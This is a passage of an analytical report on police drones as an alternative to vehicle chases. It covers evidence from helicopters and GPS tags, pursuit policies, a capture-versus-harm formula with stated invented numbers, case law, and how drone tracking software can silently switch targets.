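The comparison is weak because the 75 percent figure came from other departments, with different rules and streets. A helicopter also has to reach the car first, so drivers who escaped within the first minute are probably missing from the helicopter figures, though they would count as failures in a ground chase. Many of the helicopter pursuits began late. The most common kind involved a car that one or more suspects had already abandoned, and in many cases ground officers joined only after the suspects were on foot. Illinois police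 now catch about a third of the drivers they chase. Helicopters would look far better against that figure, but it partly depends on how readily officers give up.

Alpert had reason to conclude that helicopters reduced the risk to the public, since patrol cars slowed down and the crews could warn officers about weapons. But he did not measure injuries, compare crashes in helicopter pursuits with those in ground chases, or record whether fleeing drivers slowed down. In a sample of seven documented cases, six ended with the suspects jumping out once ground officers began following at a distance. This turns a car chase into a foot chase, which is probably safer for other motorists.

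The study also leaves open whether a driver should know about the helicopter. Crews mostly tried to go unnoticed, but if the driver was already running through junctions, they could reveal themselves in the hope that he would give up. At night they could also light up the car with a searchlight, which warned other motorists and lit the road if the driver had switched off his headlights. Alpert had not measured how the light affected suspects, but he wanted departments to adopt guidelines so that it would not encourage them "to take more risks or continue dangerous actions".

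Drones are smaller and quieter than helicopters, so a driver is less likely to notice one. But McNabb reports that BRINC's Guardian drone can carry a loudspeaker, which the company expects police to use to talk to people in the car. The driver would then know he was being followed, as he would if he noticed a helicopter, and any safety that came from his thinking he was alone would be lost.

### Can a drone keep up with a car?

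Skydio's X10, a common police model, flies at up to 45 miles an hour for 40 minutes. That is a little slower than Chula Vista's older drone and much slower than the 60 miles an hour or more that BRINC claims for Guardian. A headwind lowers all of these top speeds.

Even the X10 may be fast enough in a city, because it can fly straight while a car has to follow the streets. A driver who zigzags diagonally across a grid covers about 1.4 miles for every mile in a straight line, so a drone at 45 miles an hour can match a car averaging 63. The drone loses that advantage when the driver stays on one straight road. At 80 miles an hour on a freeway, a car gains more than a mile on the X10 every two minutes, and about two-thirds of a mile on a drone flying at 60. A zoom camera makes up for some of that distance until a building or a bend blocks the view.

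Many deadly chases are also too short for a drone to matter. One night in 2021, a sheriff's deputy in Santa Clara County, California, switched on his lights behind a Honda. He first said the driver had changed lanes and made a U-turn without signalling, though his dash camera showed the turn signal. The driver sped off, ran a red light less than a mile up the road and hit another car at 97 miles an hour, killing Philip and Precious Nievas, a brother and sister on their way home from work. The chase probably lasted about a minute. Even Chula Vista's drones, which are quick by police standards, take longer than that to arrive. A drone could have helped only if it had already been overhead, or if the deputy had let the driver go and then asked for one.

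### Spokane and Palm Springs

Police in Spokane, Washington, had better timing in July 2026. Deputies from a neighbouring county were chasing a pickup truck towards the city when the chase became too dangerous to continue. Spokane's police put a drone above the truck and kept their patrol cars out of sight. DroneXL reports that the truck slowed down, that the people inside did not know about the drone, and that police arrested one suspect. Remote following is meant to work this way. The police probably had time to get a drone into place because the chase was heading for the city.

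The pursuit came during a three-week trial in which four drones flew about 400 missions, using launch equipment that Skydio had lent to the city free of charge. The sergeant in charge said that drones led to more arrests and were "safer for everybody". The trial doesn't support the safety claim, since most of the flights were for ordinary police calls, and the report gives no injury figures and no comparison with chases. Three weeks would also be far too short to show a change in deaths. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that US police conducted 68,000 chases in 2012, and 351 people died in them, or about one death in every 190 chases. California had nearly 12,000 chases and 34 deaths in 2022, according to KFF Health News, or about one in 350. A city with a hundred chases a year would have to wait a decade or more for a fall in deaths to show up, but it could learn something sooner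 from crashes and injuries.

The chase had already become too dangerous for the deputies to continue, so without the drone they would presumably have called it off, and the driver might have slowed down anyway. If so, the drone helped the deputies make an arrest but did not prevent a crash.

DroneXL points out that the truck's driver slowed down because he didn't know about the drone, and that drivers will learn about a permanent programme. It says fewer will probably flee then, and that the results might be even better. But some drivers may look out for the drone and drive harder to get out of its range. The Spokane trial was too small and too new to show which response is more common.

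*Calif. Teen Seeking Police Chase Tracked by Drone Instead* (2026) reports that, the same month, police in Palm Springs, California, refused to chase a teenager on an electric motorcycle who seemed to want a pursuit. They tracked him from the air and sent officers in to arrest him. A rider who enjoys being chased rides dangerously because a patrol car is behind him, so removing the car ought to help more than it would with a frightened driver. Ignoring the teenager would also have avoided a chase, but he might have tried again another night.

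### Tags fired at the car

Police can also follow a car without seeing it by firing a small, sticky GPS tracker at it from close behind, usually from a launcher on the front of the patrol car. Once the tracker sticks, the officer drops back and colleagues watch the car's position on a map. Hendrix and colleagues cite field trials in which police caught 80 percent of the drivers and nobody was hurt. They also list drones as an alternative to chases but give no comparable result for them.

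That makes the evidence for tags better than the evidence for drones, though it is still limited. The 80 percent figure means less if it leaves out tags that missed, and the drivers whom officers tagged may have been slower or closer to the officers than the rest. An officer has to get near the car to fire a tag, so tagging shortens a chase but can't prevent one from starting.

Once a tag is attached, the car cannot outrun it, and the tag films nobody. But unlike a drone, it can't show a dispatcher whether the driver is running red lights or which of three people got out of the car. A department could use both, with the tag tracking the car on the freeway and a drone taking over when it stops.

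### Replacing chases or adding to them

A city may use drones both to replace chases and to follow drivers whom police would once have let go, so the effect on safety depends on how often it does each.

Let *c* be the chance that a chase ends in a crash, *f* the chance that a remote following does, and *g* the chance that a driver crashes after police let him go. If drones replace *R* chases and add *A* new followings, the roads get safer when

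*R* × (*c* − *f*) > *A* × (*f* − *g*).

Suppose that 30 percent of chases end in a crash, that 10 percent of drivers followed from the air crash, and that 5 percent of drivers crash after police let them go. The last two numbers are invented. Replacing a chase with following from the air then prevents 0.2 crashes on average, and following a driver whom police would otherwise have let go causes 0.05. A department could therefore follow up to four such drivers for every chase it replaced without increasing the total number of crashes. But if 20 percent of followed drivers crash, following just one such driver causes more crashes on average than replacing a chase prevents.

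Only *c* has been measured, and it varies a lot from place to place. Supporters can make a good argument that *f* is close to *g*. A driver who does not know about the drone cannot react to it, so he should drive as he would if police had let him go, and extra followings should cause almost no additional crashes. This stops being true if he spots the drone or when officers move in to arrest him, since he may flee again.

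Many of the helicopter pursuits in Alpert's study were probably extra chases, not replacements for ground chases. Miami-Dade allowed ground chases only for violent felonies, yet 21 of its 43 helicopter pursuits were for stolen cars. Officers would normally have let most of those drivers go. That makes the 91 percent arrest rate impressive, but it is little evidence of whether helicopters made anyone safer.

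Drones could have the same effect in cities with strict policies. The Chronicle's reporters examined 1,877 chase deaths, and in 1,562 of them the chase began with a traffic violation, a nonviolent crime or no crime at all. Strict policies tell officers to let these drivers go, but a drone makes them easy to follow. Whether police should follow them, and when they should stop, depends on what an arrest is worth.

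Police often object that more drivers will flee if officers let them go. Alpert told the Police Executive Research Forum that crime does not necessarily rise under strict pursuit policies and that he knew of no evidence that they had caused the recent increase in car thefts. Drones might still discourage drivers from fleeing, because a driver who expects to be followed home has less reason to run. Most departments could not detect this effect because they do not record how many drivers flee.

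### Records that could tell the difference

A department needs to record every driver who flees, including those nobody pursues. Otherwise, if it reports 50 chases one year, then 20 chases and 60 drivers followed by drone the next, it cannot tell whether drones replaced 30 chases or it began following drivers it used to let go.

*An Act Restricting Vehicle Pursuits*, a model state law from the Policing Project at New York University's law school, would require a report on each chase, with the reason, the times and places, the top speeds, any injuries and how it ended. But it defines a pursuit as an attempt to stop a car by an officer in an emergency vehicle, so a department could follow hundreds of drivers with drones flown from headquarters and have nothing to report. It would not have to report the drivers it let go, either. The Washington Office of Financial Management, after collecting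 the chase policies of 118 agencies, recommended standard reports and one shared records system for the whole state. That system would be a good place to add codes for drivers followed by drone and drivers let go.

For each driver who flees, the record should show whether police let him go, followed him remotely, chased him, or chased him and then handed over to a drone. It should also show whether a drone was available, how fast the driver was going before and after the patrol cars dropped back, whether he seemed to notice the drone, and whether he crashed in the next half hour or so, even if police had given up. The drone's video could supply much of this. Alpert was already asking departments in 1998 to link their air and ground units' reports.

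## When to stop following: weighing capture against harm

American police already have rules for abandoning a car chase, and a rule for drones has to start from them. The fullest set is in *Vehicular Pursuits* (2023), a guide by the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a research organisation for police leaders. PERF wrote it with a working group that Alpert chaired.

PERF wants officers to chase a car only if someone in it has committed a violent crime and would pose an imminent threat to the public if he got away. Officers could therefore chase a man who has just robbed three shops at gunpoint and will probably rob a fourth. If a man committed a simple assault and police could arrest him at home next week, the crime would not be violent enough, nor the threat imminent enough, to justify a chase.

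The threat has to come from the person's crimes. PERF does not count the danger that a driver creates by fleeing, even if the officer thinks someone in the car has a gun. Otherwise almost any traffic stop could become a chase, because a driver who flees a stop over an expired registration will soon do something dangerous. The guide includes a sample radio exchange from Burlington, North Carolina, in which such a driver speeds up and runs a stop sign, and the sergeant tells the officer to break off and report which way the car went. Officers can then look up the owner's address and visit him there. Alpert writes in the guide that when a driver turns reckless only after the police lights come on, the police "own the behavior" for as long as they keep chasing.

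PERF makes an exception for a driver who is already an extreme danger, such as someone having a medical emergency or a confused elderly person. Stopping that driver may make the road safer. If the driver gets worse after seeing the police, they should end the pursuit.

This exception is hard to keep small. In September 2017 Milwaukee began to allow chases for reckless driving and for drug dealing from cars. The city had 369 chases that year and 940 the next, two-thirds of them for reckless driving, and an officer died in a crash while chasing a reckless driver. Los Angeles chases suspected drunk drivers, which goes further than the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) would like. Michel Moore, then the city's police chief, defended this by citing the roughly 1,200 Californians who die each year in alcohol-related crashes, according to PERF's *Debating pursuit policies at our Town Hall Meeting*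 (2023). But a drunk driver may be more likely to kill someone while fleeing the police than when nobody is chasing.

### When officers must break off

Under PERF's rules, officers should end a chase in any of these situations:

- Police know who the driver is, and arresting him later would not add much risk to the public.
- They have lost the car, or it is so far ahead that carrying on is futile.
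- The officer has not given a supervisor the basic facts, such as the reason for the stop, the speed and the traffic, or no supervisor is available to oversee the chase.
- A drone, a helicopter or a GPS tag is tracking the car.
- Anyone involved, whatever their rank, decides that the risk is no longer worth it.

Officers break off a pursuit by turning off their lights and siren, slowing down, obeying traffic laws and telling the dispatcher where they are. In PERF's view, an officer who turns off the siren but keeps racing after the car makes things worse, because other drivers then get no warning of either car.

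Stanford Law School's *Vehicle Pursuits and Tactical Apprehensions* (2022), a draft model policy, requires officers to end a pursuit after 15 seconds without seeing the car, unless they know for certain where it is. They may not resume without new information and fresh approval. The draft also protects officers from discipline for ending a pursuit because they thought the risk too great.

Departments differ on what officers should do after handing a pursuit over to an aircraft. Orlando's officers turn off their emergency equipment, obey traffic laws and take directions from the aircraft's crew. Maryland's state troopers hang back but keep their emergency equipment on, which gives a driver who can still see them less reason to slow down.

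PERF's rules cover when remote following should replace a chase, but not when the following should end. PERF recommends aircraft even for cases in which officers may not chase, and expects the crew to keep watching until the driver stops and gets out. Stanford's draft is a little stricter. It allows "moving surveillance" by helicopter or unmarked car only when the offence is serious, though not necessarily violent, and there is an immediate need to make an arrest. Los Angeles does have a rule for stopping. Moore explained that officers pull back and a helicopter watches the car, but if the driver keeps running red lights, "everybody gets pulled off", presumably including the helicopter.

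### The comparison as a formula

Researchers have tried for decades to quantify the trade-off between capture and harm. *Toward the Development of a Pursuit Decision Calculus* (1999) weighed the benefits of chases against their harms, using forms that Miami-Dade officers filled in afterwards. Harm became more likely as more police units joined and as speeds rose.

Aronie and Alpert, in *16 to a dealer's 10*, compare the decision whether to chase a suspect to a bad hand at blackjack. A player with 16 against a dealer's ten will probably lose whether or not he takes another card, so he should do whichever loses less often. Chasing a thief through a city is bad, and so is letting him go. They argue that officers go wrong when they conclude that because one option is bad, the other must be good. The odds in a pursuit are much harder to work out than at blackjack, and a drone adds a third option.

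Written as a formula, the rule is to continue in a given way only if

(added chance of capture) × (harm expected if the person stays free) > (harm added by following in that way).

Each term compares following with breaking off now. The added chance of capture is the chance of catching the person this way, minus the chance that police would catch him anyway, perhaps at his home the next day. The harm expected if he stays free is the harm he would do to people before police caught him by other means. The harm added is the extra risk to everyone, including him. If several ways of following pass the test, police should choose the one for which the left side exceeds the right by the most.

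The example below measures harm in expected deaths, so a harm of 0.004 means one death for every 250 cases. All the inputs are invented, but the one for chases is plausible because it falls between the national estimate of one death per 190 chases and California's one per 350.

| Person | Way of following | Added chance of capture | Harm if free | Harm prevented | Harm added | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
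| Car thief | Chase | 0.7 | 0.0005 | 0.00035 | 0.004 | −0.00365 |
| Car thief | Drone he doesn't notice | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | +0.0003 |
| Car thief | Drone he notices, so he speeds | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | −0.0006 |
| Armed carjacker | Chase | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.004 | +0.010 |
| Armed carjacker | Drone he doesn't notice | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.0001 | +0.0159 |
| Armed carjacker | Drone he notices, so he speeds | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.001 | +0.015 |

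Police should not chase the car thief, who would have to be more than eleven times as dangerous for a chase to be worthwhile. They should follow him with a quiet drone, but call it off if he notices and starts to speed. The drone would prevent only about one death for every 3,300 thieves followed. Harms that the formula leaves out, such as filming everyone along the route, could easily outweigh that benefit.

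The carjacker is dangerous enough to justify a chase if police have nothing better. But when a drone is overhead, a chase gives up about a third of the available benefit, so a sergeant who asks only whether a chase is justified will make the wrong choice. PERF suggests calling a helicopter early and waiting until it is overhead before trying to stop a car that is likely to flee. A department could do the same with drones and might then avoid the chase entirely.

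### What the formula makes of the human rules

Most of PERF's rules follow from the formula. If police know who the driver is, they will probably catch him anyway, so a chase adds almost nothing to the chance of capture. It also adds almost nothing once the car is out of sight. If a drone is already tracking the car, a chase adds danger and hardly any chance of an arrest. Requiring a violent crime is a quick way to pick out people who are likely to do serious harm if they stay free.

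The danger of the flight counts as harm from following, because most of it should end once the police leave. PERF cites interviews in which about 75 percent of people who had fled said they would slow down once they felt safe. To feel safe, they needed about two blocks without police lights or sirens in town, or about two and a half miles on a freeway. A confused elderly driver is an exception because he stays dangerous after the police leave, so his driving counts as harm expected if he stays free.

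The expected harm of letting a suspect escape also shrinks as the crime gets older. Two hours after a carjacking, the driver is probably the carjacker, but a week later the driver may have bought the car from someone else. PERF tells departments to set a point after which officers treat the car as merely stolen, and the Illinois State Police set it at 12 hours. In the invented example, a chase stops being worthwhile once the chance that the carjacker is still driving falls below about 27 percent, but following with a quiet drone remains worthwhile throughout. Departments need to be careful when applying a time limit, because an automatic plate reader may flag a car as carjacked without showing when it was taken.

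The formula counts a fleeing driver's life as equal to a bystander's, and some people will object because the driver chose to run. But the chase after the car thief would still fail the formula's test by a wide margin if it ignored everyone in the fleeing car. They make up about 65 percent of chase deaths, so the harm of a chase would fall from 0.004 to 0.0014. Ignoring them would also give no weight to the lives of passengers who begged the driver to stop.

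It is reasonable to value arresting a thief even if he would never hurt anyone, and the formula could include a fixed value for each arrest. But to justify chasing the car thief, that value would have to be high enough to accept about one extra death for every 190 additional arrests. Someone who supports such chases has to defend roughly that trade or show that the invented numbers are badly wrong.

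The best argument for chasing more often is that the formula is applied to one case at a time, while drivers learn from what police usually do. Steve Strachan, who heads Washington State's association of sheriffs and police chiefs, told PERF's meeting that far more drivers fled after a 2021 state law restricted chases, and that the number fleeing the state patrol rose eight to ten times. Art Acevedo, then police chief in Aurora, Colorado, believed that restrictive policies were leading to more deaths. But PERF cites research that found no significant rise in fleeing when police chased less, and Stanford Law School reached the same conclusion from the policies that researchers had studied. Fleeing was also rising elsewhere, including a 150 percent increase over five years for Minnesota's state patrol. Washington's rise was much bigger, so the law may well have contributed, but nobody can say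 how much.

### The inputs nobody has measured

Of the three inputs, police have decent numbers only for the harm of a chase, and even those are incomplete. Besides the deaths, PERF reports two serious injuries and ten minor ones for every 100 chases between 2009 and 2013. A department would have to decide how many serious injuries count as much as a death.

The added chance of capture is harder to estimate than it looks. Aronie and Alpert put the share of chases that end in an arrest at about 72 percent, but they note that most of the arrests happen when the car crashes. So a sergeant who breaks off early enough to prevent crashes also gives up many of the arrests. The 72 percent is also the total chance of an arrest, while the formula uses only the increase that comes from chasing. To find that increase, departments would have to check how often they later arrest drivers they let go.

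The harm a person might do if they stay free is the hardest to estimate. Aronie and Alpert point out that researchers know nothing about the people who got away, including what they went on to do. Arrest records suggest that most drivers who flee are not very dangerous. Of the 410 chases by the sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas, in 2020, three led to murder charges and 34 to charges of driving while intoxicated. Hall and Nix found no sign that New York's extra chases reduced crime. They conclude, as Asher reports, that departments should have evidence of such a benefit before they allow more chases. Their study covered a general surge in chases, so it is little help in judging how dangerous an armed carjacker is.

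Nobody has measured how much harm a drone adds either, but trials of GPS tags offer a hint. In field trials that the manufacturer StarChase ran with federal funding, tagged drivers slowed to within ten miles an hour of the speed limit in less than two minutes on average. A driver who doesn't notice a drone has about as much reason to slow down as one who doesn't know about a tag. The trials don't show how drivers react when they notice a drone following them.

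The remote pilot usually has to guess whether the car thief has noticed the drone. With the invented numbers, continuing to follow him is worthwhile only if the chance that he has noticed and is speeding because of it is below one in three. The drone should keep following the carjacker whether or not he has noticed it.

### People on foot

Many remote pursuits of cars end with someone getting out and running, so rules on when to stop following a car should also cover foot chases. Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Foot and Vehicle Pursuits*, a later version of the model policy, allows an officer to chase someone on foot only if the officer has legal grounds to suspect an offence and the benefit of an immediate arrest outweighs the risk. Running away from police is not enough to justify a chase. The policy also bars foot chases for offences that would lead only to a citation, and it lets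 a supervisor end a chase at any time.

Under the policy, an officer who can't tell whether the benefits of a chase outweigh the risks may not chase and must use something else, such as surrounding the area or watching from the air. Even in a justified chase, the officer's aim is to keep the person in sight until it is safe to arrest him, and a drone does this well.

This caution is needed because between 12 and 48 percent of police shootings follow a foot chase, according to studies of several cities. An exhausted officer full of adrenaline can mistake a sudden movement for a threat. The harm a drone adds therefore includes any harm done when officers move in at the end. If they run at the suspect as soon as he parks, the quiet drone's 0.0001 in the example may be far too low. They could instead let him walk into a building, surround it, and wait.

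### Four hard cases

A motorcyclist can ride between lanes and along pavements where patrol cars cannot follow, so a chase is unlikely to catch him. American motorcyclists were also 29 times as likely to die as people in cars in 2019, for the same distance travelled. PERF wants departments to discourage or ban these chases, except when the rider is especially dangerous to the public. A drone can keep up with a motorcyclist, but following him is still dangerous, because a rider who panics is much more likely to die than a car driver who does. So once a motorcyclist notices the drone, police should break off earlier than they would for a driver suspected of the same crime.

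A person in a mental health crisis who runs towards a river may have committed no crime. Stanford's test then gives officers no grounds for a chase, but leaving him alone could be the worst option because he would still be in danger. The formula still works if we count harm to himself as the harm expected when he stays free, and getting him to safety as capture. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that he has a 5 percent chance of drowning if nobody reaches him. Keeping a drone high above him raises the chance of reaching him in time by 0.6, which prevents 0.03 expected deaths, and adds a risk of only 0.001. Flying it low and shouting at him through a loudspeaker raises that chance by 0.7, which prevents 0.035 expected deaths, but might add a risk of 0.04 by scaring him into the water. The remote pilot should keep the drone high, call for a boat, and tell officers to stop running. If he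 is running from the drone itself, the pilot should move it away until he slows, and keep watching if possible.

Following a driver who is a child does more harm and is often less justified. Fayetteville, North Carolina, requires officers to break off if they know that the driver is a juvenile and he is driving so unsafely that he plainly cannot handle the danger. PERF thinks breaking off may be right even after a carjacking. Nashville's police chief, John Drake, told PERF's meeting that stopping a stolen car isn't worth a life, especially when the driver is a juvenile who will not go to jail. But a remote pilot looking down at a car roof usually can't see who is driving, so a department needs a rule for what to do if it learns the driver's age partway through, and it should let officers on the ground tell the pilot. A child passenger also makes chasing more dangerous, but if the driver has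 kidnapped the child, rescuing the child is the main reason to continue, and a quiet drone is even more useful than usual.

Crowds affect both the harm a pursuit may cause and the chance of capture. A patrol car chasing someone towards a street festival could kill many people, so officers should drop back well before he gets there. A drone may also lose him among similar-looking people, which makes officers less likely to catch him and more likely to arrest the wrong person. If he is a shoplifter on foot, that is probably reason enough to stop following. But if a driver seems to be heading for the crowd on purpose, the expected harm from leaving him free is enormous, and following him will not prevent it. PERF opposes nearly all shooting at moving cars but makes an exception for an apparent terrorist attack with a vehicle.

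### Does a tireless drone remove a useful brake?

Officers break off chases largely because chases frighten them and their supervisors. A drone doesn't get tired, and its pilot sits safely in an office. People disagree about whether it is a problem that the pilot has less reason to stop.

One view is that sergeants ended chases to protect people, so if a drone protects them, there is less reason to stop. Fear and excitement also make officers worse at judging risk. Moore told PERF's meeting that officers can develop tunnel vision and need a third party to call off the chase. An early user of GPS tags told PERF that the technology calmed officers because they knew they didn't have to chase a suspect to catch him. A remote pilot who isn't weaving through traffic ought to be calmer too, and so make better decisions.

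The opposing view is that the pilot cannot judge the danger to others from his own safety. The driver may still be terrified, and a near miss at a junction looks much less alarming from 300 feet up than through a windscreen. The danger of chases also discouraged police from following people they had little reason to follow. Police would not send six patrol cars after a driver for an hour over an expired registration, but a drone could follow that driver for as long as its battery lasted, and a second drone could then take over.

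Police should be glad to lose the danger of a chase, but that danger also forced somebody to ask repeatedly whether an arrest was worth it. A department that removes the danger needs another way to get people to ask that question. It could require a supervisor to reapprove each remote pursuit every few minutes and give a reason. It could also set a minimum offence, as Stanford Law School does, so that drones could not follow people for offences too minor to justify a long search.

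### The legal floor

US constitutional law leaves the decision of when to stop following almost entirely to police departments. In *Scott v. Harris*, a 2007 U.S. Supreme Court case, a Georgia deputy tried to stop Victor Harris for driving 73 miles an hour in a 55 zone. Harris fled at more than 85. After six minutes and nearly ten miles, another deputy, Timothy Scott, rammed Harris's car from behind. It ran down an embankment and overturned, leaving Harris unable to use his arms or legs. He sued, arguing that Scott had used excessive force in violation of the Fourth Amendment.

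The Court ruled for Scott by eight votes to one, after watching video of the chase. It weighed the risk to Harris against the risk to the public, much as the formula does, and admitted that there was "no obvious way to quantify the risks on either side". It also considered blame, because Harris had chosen to flee and the people he might have hit were innocent. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that the video did not settle the matter and that a jury should decide.

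Harris also argued that the police could have protected everyone by giving up the chase. The Court replied that they did not have to take "that chance and hope[] for the best", partly because it did not want to reward people for driving so recklessly that police had to let them go. The officer who started the chase had broadcast Harris's plate number, so police had a lead. Under PERF's rules, they would not have chased him for speeding.

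The Court went further in *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014, text on FindLaw). Donald Rickard fled at more than 100 miles an hour and passed more than two dozen cars. His car spun into a parking lot and collided with police cars, but he kept trying to get away. Officers fired 15 shots, and Rickard and his passenger, Kelly Allen, died from the gunshots, the crash that followed, or both. The Court found the shooting reasonable and ruled that Allen's presence made no difference to whether the officers had violated Rickard's rights. It left open whether a passenger could bring her own claim.

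Neither ruling obliges police to chase anyone or prevents a city from adopting stricter rules, and many cities have. The rulings decide when force against a driver violates his rights, a much lower standard than whether the chase was wise. They also give little guidance on drones. Scott's ramming counted as a seizure because it deliberately ended Harris's freedom to move. A drone that only watches doesn't do that, so the Court's test for force would probably not apply until officers made the arrest.

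A drone overhead could still matter in a case like Harris's. The Court rejected his argument partly because breaking off the chase was a gamble. If police could drop back and still know where he was, the gamble would be much smaller, and ramming him would be harder to defend. The Court has not said whether it would agree.

### What a drone can measure, and who can call it off

A drone and its software could supply many of the facts that PERF wants an officer to give a supervisor over the radio. They could measure the car's speed, count the red lights it runs, estimate how close it comes to pedestrians, and time how long the car has been out of sight. They could also check from the patrol cars' GPS whether officers dropped back. A department could then set a stop rule that doesn't depend on anyone staying calm. For example, if a driver is still speeding two minutes after the patrol cars have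 gone, the drone could climb or fall back to see whether he slows. If he doesn't, the remote pilot would break off unless the suspect was violent.

The two minutes come from the StarChase trials, so a department would have to test whether they suit drones. A deeper problem with any rule of this kind is that the software can detect speeding but can't determine what the driver would do if the drone left. A drunk driver may speed whether or not anyone follows him, and breaking off would then lose the arrest without making the road safer.

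A drone or robot can't measure how much harm the person would do if he stayed free. A department could estimate this from his criminal record, but then an old arrest could expose bystanders on his route to more danger today. People have to judge that harm and what an arrest is worth, partly in advance through the list of offences, and partly at the time, by whoever is supervising.

The default when nobody makes a judgment is therefore very important. Under PERF's rules for chases, officers stop if they can't reach a supervisor, whereas tracking software carries on until someone intervenes. But applying PERF's default to every drone would be too simple. In the invented example, wrongly continuing to follow the car thief adds 0.0006 expected deaths and wrongly stopping adds half that, so breaking off is the better default unless the pilot is fairly confident that the thief hasn't noticed the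 drone. Wrongly abandoning the armed carjacker adds at least 0.015 expected deaths, so the drone should keep watching him while the patrol cars stay back and the pilot keeps trying to reach a supervisor.

Someone also has to be able to overrule the default. PERF allows anyone in a chase to call it off, because the driver of the first patrol car may be too focused on the suspect to notice a school letting out. In a remote following, that should include the pilot and every officer nearby, and Stanford's protection from discipline should cover those who do. The pilot has to be watching to use this power, and one person supervising several drones may not look at the right screen until the driver has run several red lights. A department that lets one person supervise several drones should therefore assign someone to each remote following who has nothing else to watch.

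## How well the machines keep hold of the right target, and how they are tested

Following a fleeing car remotely works only if officers end up stopping the same car. Tracking software can usually follow a car along an open street, but it can go wrong in the few seconds the car is under a bridge, and the remote pilot may not notice.

### How software follows a car

Tracking software works through the video frame by frame, usually in five steps. First, a neural network trained on labelled pictures draws a box around each car and person it detects and gives each box a confidence score. Small objects are harder to detect. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and shows 200 metres of street, a car is about 43 pixels long and a person seen from above is about five pixels across. Zooming in until the picture shows only 30 metres makes the car nearly 300 pixels long, but leaves most of the street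 out of view.

Next, the software links each box to one in the previous frame. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour) moves only half a metre between frames, so its new box overlaps most of its old one and is easy to match. The software also has to correct for the drone's own movement, which makes parked cars appear to move.

The third step is prediction. The software keeps a running estimate of the car's position and speed, often with a Kalman filter, which also calculates how uncertain the estimate is. When a tree or a bridge hides the car, the software has no new boxes to correct the estimate, so it moves the expected position forward at the car's last known speed and widens the area in which it will accept a match.

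When cars emerge on the far side, the software has to recognise the right one. It turns the image of each car into a list of numbers describing its appearance and compares that list with the one it stored before the target disappeared. Colour and shape help, but the licence plate is usually hidden from a camera looking steeply down.

Finally, the software turns the camera to keep the chosen box in the middle of the picture and moves the drone to stay within range. This can hide a mistake, because if the software has picked the wrong car, it points the camera at that car and the right one may drive out of the picture. Many trackers also keep updating their stored description of the target, so within seconds of such a mistake they are comparing new frames with the wrong car.

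### A target switch in four seconds

Suppose the fleeing car is travelling at 15 metres a second when it passes under a wide freeway interchange that hides it for four seconds. If it holds its speed, it will travel 60 metres. But the driver may accelerate or brake, say at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but not extreme. The car's distance from the predicted spot is then half the acceleration times the square of the time:

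½ × 3 × 4² = 24 metres.

The car could therefore be anywhere in a stretch of road 48 metres long. How many cars fit in that stretch depends on the traffic:

| Traffic | Road taken up by each car | Cars in 48 m, one lane | Cars in 48 m, two lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, two seconds apart | about 35 m | 1 or 2 | about 3 |
| Moving, one second apart | about 20 m | 2 or 3 | about 5 |
| Queuing | about 7 m | 7 | 14 |

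If we also assume that one car in five is close enough in size and colour to pass for the right one, the other 13 cars in the two-lane queue would include two or three look-alikes on average, and about one such queue in 18 would have none. With two other cars in the stretch, there would be no look-alike nearly two times in three.

The gap's length matters most, because the uncertainty grows with the square of the time. If the interchange hid the car for two seconds, the stretch would be only 12 metres long, with room for one or two queuing cars per lane. A remote pilot can shorten a gap by flying ahead to the exit or by moving to one side to look under the bridge, but neither helps if the driver stops under the interchange and changes cars.

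Small risks also add up over a long pursuit. If each gap in tracking carries a 5 percent chance of an unnoticed switch, a drone that follows a car through ten gaps has about a 40 percent chance of ending up following the wrong car.

When software finds several plausible matches, it should show them all to the remote pilot and let the pilot choose. The pilot should also tell officers by radio that the identification has become uncertain, so that they check the plate before stopping anyone. Remote pilots who steer the camera by hand can also follow the wrong target, so software should be compared with a person doing the same job.

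### Why a high score can hide a lost suspect

Skydio told World Cup host cities that its drones let police "lock on and never lose sight", according to sUAS News's *Drone as first responder? NYPD's 'zero-failure' World Cup security goes up in smoke* (2026). Researchers can measure how often a tracker loses its target, but the usual measures suit traffic surveys better than pursuits.

An identity switch occurs when the software's label for a real object changes, as when "car 7" becomes "car 12". Researchers count these switches over a whole video, but the count does not show how long each mistake lasted.

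IDF1 measures how consistently the labels stay with the same objects. It pairs each label with one real object for the whole video, choosing the pairs that give the best total. The score is

IDF1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false + missed),

where "correct" is the number of boxes that fit the pairing, "false" is the number that don't, and "missed" is the number of times a real object lacked its paired label.

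HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) measures both whether the software found the objects and whether it kept the same label on each object. It is the square root of the product of detection accuracy and association accuracy. Each correct box gets an association score, which is the number of frames in which its label and its object appear together divided by the number in which either appears. Association accuracy is the average of these scores over all correct boxes. Researchers then average HOTA over strict and loose standards for how well a box must fit its object.

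Suppose a drone films a fleeing car and a look-alike for 1,000 frames, and the software draws a perfect box around each car in every frame. After frame 50, it swaps their labels and never swaps them back. The police follow the label that the fleeing car started with, so they follow the wrong car for the remaining 950 frames. The second column of scores is for the same scene with 20 more cars, all tracked without error.

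| Measure | The two cars alone | With 20 other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Identity switches | 2 | 2 |
| IDF1 | 95% | 99.5% |
| HOTA | 93% | 99.4% |
| Time police followed the right car | 5% | 5% |

IDF1 is high because its best pairing matches the suspect's label with the stranger, whom the label followed for longer. Both scores also treat every car in the picture as equally important, so tracking 20 bystanders perfectly nearly cancels out the one error that matters. A department that buys software because of such a score could get a system that tracks traffic well but loses the suspect.

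Some tests mark one target in the first frame and score how long the software's box stays on it. These come closer to what police need, but they too usually report an average over many videos. A police buyer would want to know how often the software ended up on the wrong target without warning anyone.

The test footage is also unlike a pursuit. Two widely used sets of drone video are VisDrone, which researchers filmed over 14 Chinese cities, and UAVDT, which consists mostly of road traffic. Both include some night scenes, but the drivers are going about ordinary business and don't switch off their headlights, turn into garages or try to evade a drone. A police drone at night may also rely on a thermal camera, which shows heat and not colour, so the software loses one of its best ways of telling two cars apart. A high score on these sets would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence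 that the software could follow a driver who is trying to get away.

### Lost links, wind, noise and falling drones

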